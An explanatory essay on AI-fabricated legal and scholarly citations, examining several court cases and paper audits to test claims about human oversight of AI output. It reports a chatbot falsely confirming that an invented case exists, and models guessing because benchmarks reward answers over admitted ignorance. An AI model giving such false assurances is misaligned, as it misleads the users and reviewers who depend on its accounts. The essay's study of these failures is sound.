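# What Unchecked AI Citations Show About the Limits of Human Oversight

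## The argument from unchecked citations

In the debate about AI, a fabricated citation is a reference to a source that an AI system invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that made-up references were rare in court papers before lawyers and litigants started using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lawyers, judges, consultants and scientists have since put their names to documents that contain them. Looking up a source takes minutes, and getting caught can have serious consequences, so many people take these failures as a warning about human review in general. They doubt that people who miss an invented court case will catch the less visible mistakes of more capable systems. The case that made the problem famous is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023.

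### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year period. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), by Judge P. Kevin Castel, describes what followed. ChatGPT's first reply made the legal point without citing any case. Schwartz then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued.

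Schwartz could not practise before that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing of 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. Judge Castel also searched and could not find all of them, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca filed excerpts, including excerpts of six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The volume and page number in its citation belong to a different case.

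Schwartz did not admit until 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT. On 22 June Castel held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named on an invented opinion. He based his finding of bad faith on more than the first filing, writing that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up in March or April.

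The software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other professionals. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, contained 116 cases by then and 1,455 in May 2026.

### Where invented references come from, and how to check one

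A language model learns from a large body of writing which strings of text are plausible. It can learn the form of a legal citation (two parties, a volume, a page, a court, a year) from examples, but no pattern determines which case is at volume 925, page 1339. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts like this, using birthdays as its example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

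Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. But most of the tests that developers use give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title.

Newer models still produce false case citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. The share that matched no real case, or paired a name with the wrong volume and page, was around 25% for early models, 1.23% for the best version of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Connecting a model to real legal sources does not eliminate errors either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation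 in which commercial research tools with such a connection erred on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

A complete check of a citation, based on questions that Liu and colleagues drew from errors in actual filings, asks whether the case exists, whether its name matches the volume and page, whether the passage is on the cited page, whether the quoted words are there, and whether the decision supports the point. Anyone can answer the first two questions in minutes with a free database such as CourtListener. The last can require reading the whole opinion, and some of the material requires subscriptions that people without a lawyer rarely have. A citation to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for is a misrepresented citation, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that a tool that only confirms existence will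 miss it. Mata's filing contained both nonexistent cases and misrepresented citations. The argument about human review draws its force from the nonexistent cases, because a reviewer can discover those without reading an opinion.

### The argument and its two conclusions

A lawyer who must sign a filing drafted with ChatGPT is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Under American federal rules, the signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry, a duty Castel described as a "gatekeeping role". Much AI regulation also relies on human review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calls such review "a load-bearing premise" of AI governance and gives the example of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and deal with their anomalies.

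Doubts about such arrangements are much older than chatbots. Researchers first studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, repeats their distinction between omission errors, which are missing a problem because the machine didn't detect it, and commission errors, which are following a machine's wrong advice. A lawyer who cites an invented case because ChatGPT produced it has made a commission error.

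The argument from citations to human review in general has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The reviewers have the training to do the job.
2. They have strong reasons to get it right.
3. The check is easy.
4. They still let fabricated citations through.
5. Therefore human review will fail more often where the check is hard.

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* presents a popular version of the argument. It treats the court cases as one example of a wider habit of trusting AI instead of checking it, and quotes researchers who have found the same habit in the laboratory. Naito points to invented references that passed peer review, but his main argument is that AI lets people submit more material than reviewers have time to review.

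*Mata* fits the premises less neatly than its fame suggests. Schwartz had litigated for some thirty years, but in state courts, and the question depended on federal law he did not know. The penalties for a false filing were real, but he testified about the first case he could not find that he "just never thought it could be made up". Penalties give people little reason to check for a danger they have not thought of, though lawyers who filed invented cases after 2023 have much less of an excuse. LoDuca was relying on a colleague of more than twenty-five years, which is hardly automation bias. A partner takes the same risk by signing a junior's memo unread, even if no AI was used.

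People draw two conclusions from the argument. The strong conclusion is that human review cannot work. Royce Priem argues this in *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an essay on Futurium, a European Commission forum. Priem's example is Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, whose lawyers had also filed citations to cases that did not exist. Priem reasons that if reviewers of that calibre miss an AI system's confident errors, then "no review process built on human cognition can" catch them.

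This argument assumes that the firm's lawyers checked the citations as carefully as they could. An invented case could also end up in a filing because nobody checked. In *Mata*, human reviewers did catch the fakes, first Avianca's lawyers and then the court, simply by searching for the cases. Avianca's lawyers had a motive that Mata's side lacked, since an opponent gains from finding a bad citation, but they were still people reviewing AI-generated text. Their success is enough to refute the claim that no arrangement of human review can work.

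The modest conclusion is that nobody should simply assume that human review works. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not in itself produce better decisions, and that oversight has to be built around the known weaknesses of both the people and the system. A handful of well-documented failures is enough to support the modest conclusion, but not to show how often review fails or what share of errors it stops. Anyone who accepts the strong conclusion should stop relying on reviewers altogether, but the modest one is only a reason to ask for measurements before deciding.

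### Checking and recognising

A reviewer who stops an error has done two things: looked at the output, and seen that it was wrong. The checking rate is the share of outputs that a reviewer actually examines against independent evidence. The recognition rate is the share of errors that the reviewer spots among the outputs actually examined. Multiplying them gives the catch rate, the share of all errors that review stops:

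**catch rate = checking rate × recognition rate**

Suppose a reviewer checks 40% of citations and recognises 95% of the fakes among them. Out of 100 fakes, the reviewer would check about 40 and catch 38, a catch rate of 38%. Of the 62 missed, 60 would be missed because nobody checked them. Perfect recognition would raise the catch rate only to 40%, while checking twice as many citations would raise it to 76%.

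The multiplication is exact only when errors are as common in the checked outputs as in the unchecked ones. A reviewer who is good at spotting suspicious citations will catch more errors than the formula predicts, and one who looks up familiar cases but accepts obscure ones unchecked will catch fewer. There is some reason to worry about the second habit. Liu and colleagues found that the oldest ChatGPT models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations each in the legal record, while the median for some GPT-4o models was as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of time has less for each one.

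Because the definition requires "independent evidence", asking the same chatbot again does not add to the checking rate. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". His accounts of when and why he asked conflict, but the exchange would not count as a check under any of them.

An unchecked citation is evidence about the first factor but provides little evidence about the second. LoDuca examined none of the cases, so his catch rate was zero no matter how well he could tell a real decision from an invented one. He probably could have told them apart, since Castel thought the opening passages of *Varghese* were enough to show that it was nonsense.

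Schwartz fits the argument poorly because he did look up some of the citations. He confirmed two of ChatGPT's citations in his firm's database. He also searched for *Varghese* and "couldn't find it", though Castel could not tell whether he did so before the first filing or only before the lawyers sent in the copies. Schwartz said he had supposed that the case was unpublished or hard to get at. On that account, he ran about the easiest check there is and failed to recognise what the result meant. Castel more harshly concluded that by the time of the April affidavit, Schwartz knew there was a high probability that the case did not exist and avoided confirming it.

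Fields where people do look at the material provide better evidence on whether they can recognize errors, and that evidence is more relevant to worries about hard checks than unread case citations are. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested scores from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even though they could see the image throughout. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people had opened enough information to tell that the software was mistaken but went along with it anyway.

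To reach the conclusion, we therefore need to know how each rate changes as the check gets harder, which the court cases cannot show. Studies of people supervising AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little guidance, come closest to showing this, because an agent's mistake may be a silent error, one that gives no visible sign such as a failed test. The premises need other evidence. Case reports from organisations with several layers of review bear on whether training protects anyone, and experiments with payments, warnings and instruction show whether a reason to be right makes people check. Counts of court cases and audits of published papers bear on how often fabricated citations get through, which no single case can establish. Mathematical models of when a reviewer checks, and the experiments that test them, bear on whether people will actually make an easy check.

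## Case reports of review that failed at several levels

*Mata* involved two lawyers at one firm. Many organisations have more people who can check a draft before it reaches readers, so one could object to the argument from citations that the extra people will catch what one careless lawyer misses. Six episodes from 2025 and 2026 test that objection. Five are court matters in which sworn statements, judgments or a firm's own list of corrections show who could have checked the citations, who did, and who found the errors. The sixth is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government.

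### Reviewers who relied on one another

The fullest record comes from *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in Los Angeles. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who decides particular questions on the court's behalf. In April 2025 he asked both sides for short briefs on whether he should inspect internal documents that State Farm wanted to keep confidential. The brief from the plaintiff's two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, contained invented material. Wilner made the lawyers explain themselves under oath, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published their statements with his sanctions order.

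Trent Copeland of Ellis George, the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for a trial. On 9 April he e-mailed his colleagues an outline containing case citations, without telling them that he had made it partly with AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw's research assistant and Google's Gemini). Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the brief. He looked up the cases he had found himself but not the ones in Copeland's outline, which he believed were "already cite checked". Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, commented on the general argument and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland's firm filed the brief, and Copeland assumed that someone had checked them.

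Wilner later found something wrong with about nine of the brief's 27 citations. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations from real cases were made up.

Vahedy's part in this shows that a reviewer can check many citations without catching any fabrications. By Copeland's account, the drafting team added most of the authorities themselves, so Vahedy may have looked up more than half of the citations. But he checked the ones from his own research, where fabrications were unlikely, and trusted the ones that came from an AI system. Multiplying his checking rate by his recognition rate would greatly overstate his catch rate, because the errors were concentrated in the citations he didn't check.

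Extra reviewers help most when their misses are unrelated. If three people each caught half of the errors independently, only one error in eight would get past all of them. In *Lacey*, the lawyers didn't check because they trusted one another, so they all missed the same things. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI research tools until they had completed training, but that rule didn't cover an outline from another firm, and nobody at K&L Gates asked Copeland how he had produced it.

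On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing errors in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) is a letter of 18 April to the judge, signed by Andrew Dietderich, explaining what went wrong. He wrote that the firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and that the training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion had not followed the policy. The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing legal citations, which should have caught the errors even if the person using AI was careless, but that review missed them too.

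Accounts of the case give different totals for the errors, and Dietderich's letter gives none. The schedule attached to the letter has 21 entries for the motion and 21 for other documents in the case. Neither figure is a count of AI fabrications. Some entries contain several corrections, and Dietderich thought manual mistakes had at least partly caused some of the motion's errors. He did not believe AI had caused any of the errors in the other documents. Many of the motion's entries keep the cited case but correct the page number, the volume or the quoted words. Finding these mistakes takes more than confirming that the case exists, but a reviewer with the decision open could quickly spot a wrong page or an invented quotation.

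If Dietderich was right that AI had no part in the 21 entries for the other documents, the firm's citation review was also missing ordinary human mistakes, and it would have been a weak safeguard with or without AI. In his letter, he did not say whether the reviewers had looked up the citations and overlooked the discrepancies, or had never looked them up. Priem's argument that no human review can work, which used this firm as its example, depends on the reviewers having looked up the citations and still missed the discrepancies.

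In Georgia, fabricated citations appeared in a judge's ruling. Hannah Payne, convicted of murder in 2023, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney who opposed the request, used AI to draft her briefs and a proposed order, which a lawyer prepares for the judge to adopt. She did not verify the citations. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's decision in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the trial judge's September 2025 order had nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

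The judge, Jewel Scott, seems to have edited the draft before signing it. Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* compared Leslie's 37-page proposal with Scott's 33-page order and found the same number of citations in both, so the editing apparently shortened the text without changing the citations. A reader can improve a document's length and wording without checking any of its sources, much as LoDuca did when he read the *Mata* filing for style.

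The district attorney's name was also on the briefs. The Georgia Supreme Court admonished her office. Justice LaGrua dissented in part, writing that a district attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". LaGrua had a point, since nobody who runs a large office can redo everyone's work. But a judge who sees a senior lawyer's name on a brief may assume that a second person has checked it. If the senior lawyer relies on the junior one, and the judge relies on both, a citation can get through without any of them looking it up.

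In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report was on the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's staff and the department's officials had both handled the text before publication. Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's recommendations still stood.

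### Reviewers who had a warning

Some of these people could have said they had no reason to be suspicious, but others had been warned. Copeland had read the California bar's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check its output. Sullivan & Cromwell's training explicitly covered invented citations. These were general warnings, of the kind Willison had once expected to protect the professions. Two courts also recorded what happened after someone told lawyers that particular citations in their own briefs were false.

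In *Lacey*, Wilner received the brief at about noon on Monday 14 April 2025 and looked up several of the cases. He could not find *Booth v. Allstate*, and a long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products* was not in that decision. At about four o'clock he e-mailed the lawyers to ask about both. Two hours later they filed a new version that corrected those two references but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Vahedy had checked the replacement text, but nobody had checked the rest. Vahedy told Wilner that the team had included the two references "inadvertently".

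Keech later explained that he had known by then that something was wrong with the citation check. He had been confident that the problems were mostly limited to what Wilner had found, and thought that trouble uploading the document had probably caused them. The lawyers were wrong to treat Wilner's findings as complete. He had looked up only some of the citations, so two failures among them were a reason to expect more among the rest.

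The Alabama Supreme Court dealt with a worse repeat in April 2026. *Ibach v. Stewart* (McCool, 2026) was an appeal in a family dispute over two trusts. The appellants' lawyer, W. Perry Hall, filed an opening brief full of misquoted and nonexistent authorities. In their response, the other side's lawyers named six cases they could not find and several real ones that did not contain the words Hall had quoted.

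Hall addressed this in one footnote of his reply. He admitted to misquoting two law journal articles, blamed his first use of an AI research tool, and promised that the mistake would "not recur". In the next sentence he cited several authorities, and the second and third were cases that did not exist. One of those, supposedly a 2011 decision involving the insurer USAA, was among the six his opponents had just told him they could not find. The volume and page he gave belong to a custody dispute between a mother and a child's grandparents. Hall cited the invented decision several more times in the same brief.

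Justice Cook, who agreed with the decision, found it hard to imagine how this could happen unless Hall had used AI to write the apology. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered Hall to pay $17,200 to the other side. It also barred him from filing anything else there unless another lawyer in good standing co-signed it. Adding a reviewer did not help in *Lacey*, but anyone who co-signs for Hall will know why the court wants a second signature and will have little excuse for assuming that he has checked his own work.

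Wilner got better results by ordering a complete check and naming who had to do it. On 15 April he required Copeland or Keech to review every citation and quotation personally and to swear to the result. Both did, and Vahedy ran his own check. By Friday, Copeland and Keech had each submitted a list of the same ten citations to correct, including a second nonexistent case that Wilner's e-mail had not mentioned. The lists were not independent, since Copeland had compared his findings with his colleagues'. Even so, lawyers who had caught none of these errors before filing on Monday could identify them by Friday. Their recognition rate was high once they looked, so almost all of the failure came from a low checking rate.

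*Payne* shows that an order to check citations can lead to much more checking without catching every error. At the hearing in March 2026, Leslie said she did not believe that the false citations had been in her version of the order. The Georgia justices told her to explain in writing, and a week later she acknowledged using AI and identified twelve more bad citations in her earlier briefs. She missed at least one other, which the court found. She also described one of the twelve as a real case that did not support her point, but the justices could find no such case.

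Noland's lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal over an employment dispute, used ChatGPT to improve his brief. According to Mixon, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he then ran the result through Claude, Gemini and Grok, three chatbots from other companies, before filing. He had not read the cases himself, and having more chatbots review the brief was no substitute for reading them. One lawyer's experience can't support the broad conclusion drawn by Mixon, a managing attorney at the court that heard the appeal, that AI cannot verify AI. A tool that fetched each decision and searched it for the quoted words would have exposed the fabrications, whoever built it.

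In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 after he filed an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so confirming that they existed would not have exposed most of the false quotations.

### Who found the errors

The six episodes line up as follows.

| Episode | Who could have checked | What they did | Who found the errors |
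|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Lawyers at two firms | One checked only his own research; the others assumed someone else was checking | The special master, when he looked up cases that interested him |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | The lawyers who prepared the motion; a separate citation review | The lawyers did not follow the AI policy; the citation review missed the errors | Opposing lawyers |
| *Ibach* | The appellants' lawyer | He relied on AI output, even after a warning | Opposing lawyers, then the court |
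| *Payne* | The prosecutor and her office; the defence; the trial judge | The prosecutor did not verify the citations; the defence did not read all the cases; the judge adopted them | The state's highest court |
| *Noland* | The plaintiff's lawyer; opposing lawyers | He consulted other chatbots; they did not notice | The appeal court |
| Deloitte | Deloitte's staff; the government department | They let the report go out with the errors in it | An outside academic |

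In all six episodes, the first person to find an error had neither written nor approved the document. In two of them, opposing lawyers found the errors first. Sullivan & Cromwell learned of its mistakes from the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, as Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* also reports. Dietderich telephoned Boies Schiller's lawyers to thank them. In *Ibach*, Justice Mendheim called the opposing lawyer the "first gatekeeper" against this kind of misconduct.

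The lawyer who files a brief and the opposing lawyer both have reasons to care whether its citations are real, but the opponent has more to gain from checking. The filer risks a penalty for a fake citation, but checking takes time and can only take away a helpful precedent. An opponent who finds a fake citation gains an argument, and possibly money. The lawyers in *Ibach* recovered the cost of investigating Hall's invented citations. An opponent also reads more sceptically, having started out wanting the other side's authorities to be wrong.

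Lawyers with a motive to check their opponents' citations can still fail to do so. Payne was serving a life sentence, and her appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, had a strong reason to attack an order that relied on nonexistent cases, but he missed them. He apologised to the Georgia Supreme Court and admitted, as Law&Crime reports, that he sometimes doesn't read all the cases his opponents cite. The defendants' lawyers in *Noland* also didn't notice a problem until the court raised it. They may have felt little need to read the plaintiff's cases closely, because the California Supreme Court had already rejected one of her main arguments in an earlier decision. The defendants won the appeal.

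Opponents therefore caught the fabrications in two of the four cases where they had a brief to answer. (*Lacey* is not counted because the parties filed at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers had no brief to answer.) The California court gave future opponents a financial reason to check when it refused to award the *Noland* defendants any sanctions money, partly because they had not alerted it to the false quotations. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* concludes that a lawyer who misses an opponent's fabrications may lose the chance to recover costs for them.

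Judges found the errors in *Lacey*, *Payne* and *Noland*, and in Hall's reply brief, which his opponents had no chance to answer. A judge has to base the ruling on real law, but gains nothing from embarrassing either side. Wilner looked up the citations because, he wrote, the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He added that he had nearly put invented authorities into an order of his own. Both references he queried seemed to support the plaintiff strongly. A reader who looks up the most helpful cases first may catch more fabrications than one who picks at random, because a language model can invent a case that fits the argument perfectly, while real cases seldom do.

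That may also help explain why the Georgia trial judge caught nothing. Scott was working from a text that gave reasons for ruling in the State's favour, and did not need to be persuaded by each case. The Georgia Supreme Court told Scott to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had drafted.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, exposed the errors in the Deloitte report, though he was not checking it for a client or a court ruling. He became suspicious when the report credited a colleague with a book that sounded well outside her field. He knew her work, so he could recognise the fabrication before looking anything up. The department could not have planned for a reader with that knowledge, and he could find the error only because the government had published the report.

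### What the cases leave out

Much of the apparent contrast in the table between useless insiders and effective outsiders comes from how such cases become public. If a colleague notices an invented case before the brief is filed, someone deletes it and no judge writes an opinion about it. Vahedy said he had verified all the cases he found on Westlaw, and the public knows about that routine work only because a different part of the same brief went wrong. A collection of failures includes almost none of the times review succeeded, so it cannot show how often review catches errors, even at the firms involved.

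Case reports also leave out failures that nobody discovered, so they could make review look better than it is as easily as worse. The California court ended its opinion by noting that it had caught these hallucinations, but that others circulate and people come to believe them. If Wilner had been a little less curious, *Booth v. Allstate* might have ended up in a judicial order.

The professionals in these cases may not be typical either. Courts tend to write at length about extreme conduct and to publish opinions they want other lawyers to read. The California court called its dispute unremarkable apart from the fabrications, and published the decision as a warning because no court in the state had addressed the problem. The Alabama court called Hall's conduct "particularly egregious". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme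 Court* (2026) describes Leslie's suspension as a warning to trial judges as well as lawyers. Sullivan & Cromwell, by contrast, drew attention because readers expected such a prestigious firm to know better.

Much of the detail about who trusted whom also comes from people who were facing punishment. Swearing that they had assumed a colleague had checked was less damaging than swearing that they knew nobody had. Wilner, who questioned the *Lacey* lawyers at a hearing, saw no reason to doubt them, and their accounts were consistent with each other. But nobody observed these reviewers at work, and the six records are not enough to tell how often lawyers with the same workload and the same trusted colleagues open the cases before they sign.

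## Counts of cases and audits of published papers

Case reports can show how a fabricated citation got past several lawyers, but not how often that happens. People who want a number usually cite the database of Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who collects court decisions about AI-invented material. Several research teams have also searched published scientific papers for references to works that do not exist. Their audits are more useful for judging how well review works, because the researchers looked up references whether or not anyone had complained about them.

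### The database of court decisions

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. By late November 2026 he had 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

An entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, but he uses his judgment to include some decisions where nobody confirmed that the party had used AI. The material is usually a fabricated citation but can also be a false quotation or a misrepresented citation. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters listed on 19 October 2026, someone had cited a real authority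 for a point it does not support.

The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026, when it contained 2,184 cases, and analysed the 1,492 from the United States. In 885 of those, the party represented themselves. Lawyers were involved in 587, and only 116 of those entries recorded a professional sanction. Many of Charlotin's entries from January 2026 ended in a warning. One concerns a brief that the judge never examined for invented material, and Charlotin's own citation-checking software found the problems.

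By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for about 60% of the American cases. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* puts 64% of its entries in this group and 18% in the group involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. These cases are evidence about human review only if the people involved were trained to do the checking. We learn little about expert review from a tenant who has never heard of invented cases and has no subscription to a legal database, so the relevant American figure is 587, not 1,492 or 2,334.

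The number of entries involving American lawyers has grown quickly. Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. The first two numbers may be too low because Charlotin had to find those cases after the fact, but he is unlikely to have missed enough to explain the rise.

Most of these lawyers had few colleagues who could have checked their work. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms in 114 of the American lawyer cases decided by early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than a thousand lawyers. Failures involving several layers of review, like those at K&L Gates and Sullivan & Cromwell, are therefore unusual in the database. This may be because colleagues at large firms catch many fabrications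 before filing. But small practices also dominate the American profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and nobody knows how many AI-drafted briefs come from firms of each size.

The most recent figures seem to show a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth quarter up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

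Part of the decline may come from cases Charlotin has not found yet. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if the quarters go by the date of the decision. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which charted the database up to mid-December 2025, counted 719. Some of the other 225 decisions will date from the last two weeks of 2025, but he probably found well over a hundred of them months late. The drop between the first and third quarters of 2026 is 86 cases, so late finds could shrink it considerably or even erase it.

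### The missing denominator

A case gets into the database only after a series of events. An AI system has to invent something, the person filing has to miss it, someone else has to notice, and a court has to write about it. If we ignore the fact that one case can contain several fabrications, the total is roughly:

**recorded cases = fabrications in drafts × share missed before filing × share that someone finds and a court writes about**

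The argument about human review concerns the share of invented citations that people fail to catch before filing, which we can't work out from the total number of recorded cases alone. That total could fall because models invent fewer citations, because lawyers check more, or because judges have grown tired of writing about the subject. Charlotin gives the first explanation. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in models up to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, but the models people used in 2026 are newer than any they tested.

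Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates a rate by dividing about 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023. The result is one in 41,000, and Clio, which sells software to law firms, concludes that hallucinations are extraordinarily rare as a share of all filings.

Clio admits that its numerator leaves out fabrications nobody caught and that its denominator includes filings drafted without AI. The rate among AI-drafted filings depends on how many there were, which nobody has measured. Clio estimates that the 40 million cases contain about 200 million filings. If people used AI to draft one in a hundred of those, there would be one recorded case of fabrication for every 2,100 AI-drafted filings. If they used it for one in a thousand, there would be one for every 210. Many of the 200 million filings presumably cite no case law.

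Even an exact count of AI-drafted filings would not reveal what share of fabrications lawyers catch. Calculating that share requires the total number of fabrications in drafts, including those that a lawyer deletes before anyone else sees them. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That is a reasonable answer to people who fear that invented cases are overwhelming the courts, but it doesn't show whether lawyers are stopping nearly all fabrications or only a small share.

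An audit of randomly chosen briefs would at least show how many fabrications get filed, whether or not an opponent objects. Liu and colleagues took a step towards this when they ran their own checking software on state supreme court briefs written before language models were in use. The software found several citation errors, which suggests that mistakes can stay in court records for years. Audits of scientific papers have been much larger, helped by free catalogues that list most of the world's scholarly work.

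### Searching the papers themselves

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each reference's title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1%. Many of the remaining references were to news articles or web pages, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. The team used a language model to remove the non-academic references and repair the titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the references that were still unmatched.

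A title that still has no match could belong to a real but obscure work, so Zhao and colleagues tracked the share of unmatched references over time rather than labeling any single reference as fabricated. The share was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they treated that level as the normal rate of human and software error. Anything above it is their estimate of hallucinated references. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% had no match in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4% of references.

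The subtraction protects against the kind of error that invalidated another audit. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a second look at references in survey papers about AI, withdraws its first version's finding that 17% of the references could not be traced. When extracting references from PDF files, the software had joined identifiers to the text that followed and mistaken fragments of tables for references. Mistakes like these should be about as common in papers from 2021 as in papers from 2025, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels out most of them.

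Zhao and colleagues estimated these rates for August 2025:

| Archive | Contents | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles, mostly biomedical | 0.27% | 8,140 |

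The steepest rise in hallucinated references began in mid-2024. If the trend continued to the end of 2025, the four archives gained about 147,000 of them that year. Most affected papers contained only a few, scattered among real references.

These estimates could be too high if researchers also began citing more works that the catalogues don't cover. But Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in fields and individual papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use, as one would expect if AI caused the rise. The estimates could also be too low, because in the last step the team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented title that had already spread would pass. The team also did not look for misrepresented citations, which they believe are more common than invented ones.

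Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare this audit with one that Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet in 2026. Topaz's team focused on the roughly 97 million references in open-access PubMed Central articles that had an identifying number (a DOI or PubMed ID). They looked for numbers that led to a different work from the one cited, searched for the cited title in other databases, and checked the suspicious cases by hand. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

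Both audits found rapid growth, but their figures differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers. Much of the gap probably comes from the roughly 28 million references that had no identifying number. A work that doesn't exist has no DOI, so Topaz's team would usually have found an invented reference only if it came with an invented or borrowed number. Their figures are best treated as a minimum. The team also did not claim that AI had produced every fabrication, since some may come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research.

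### What moderators and reviewers let through

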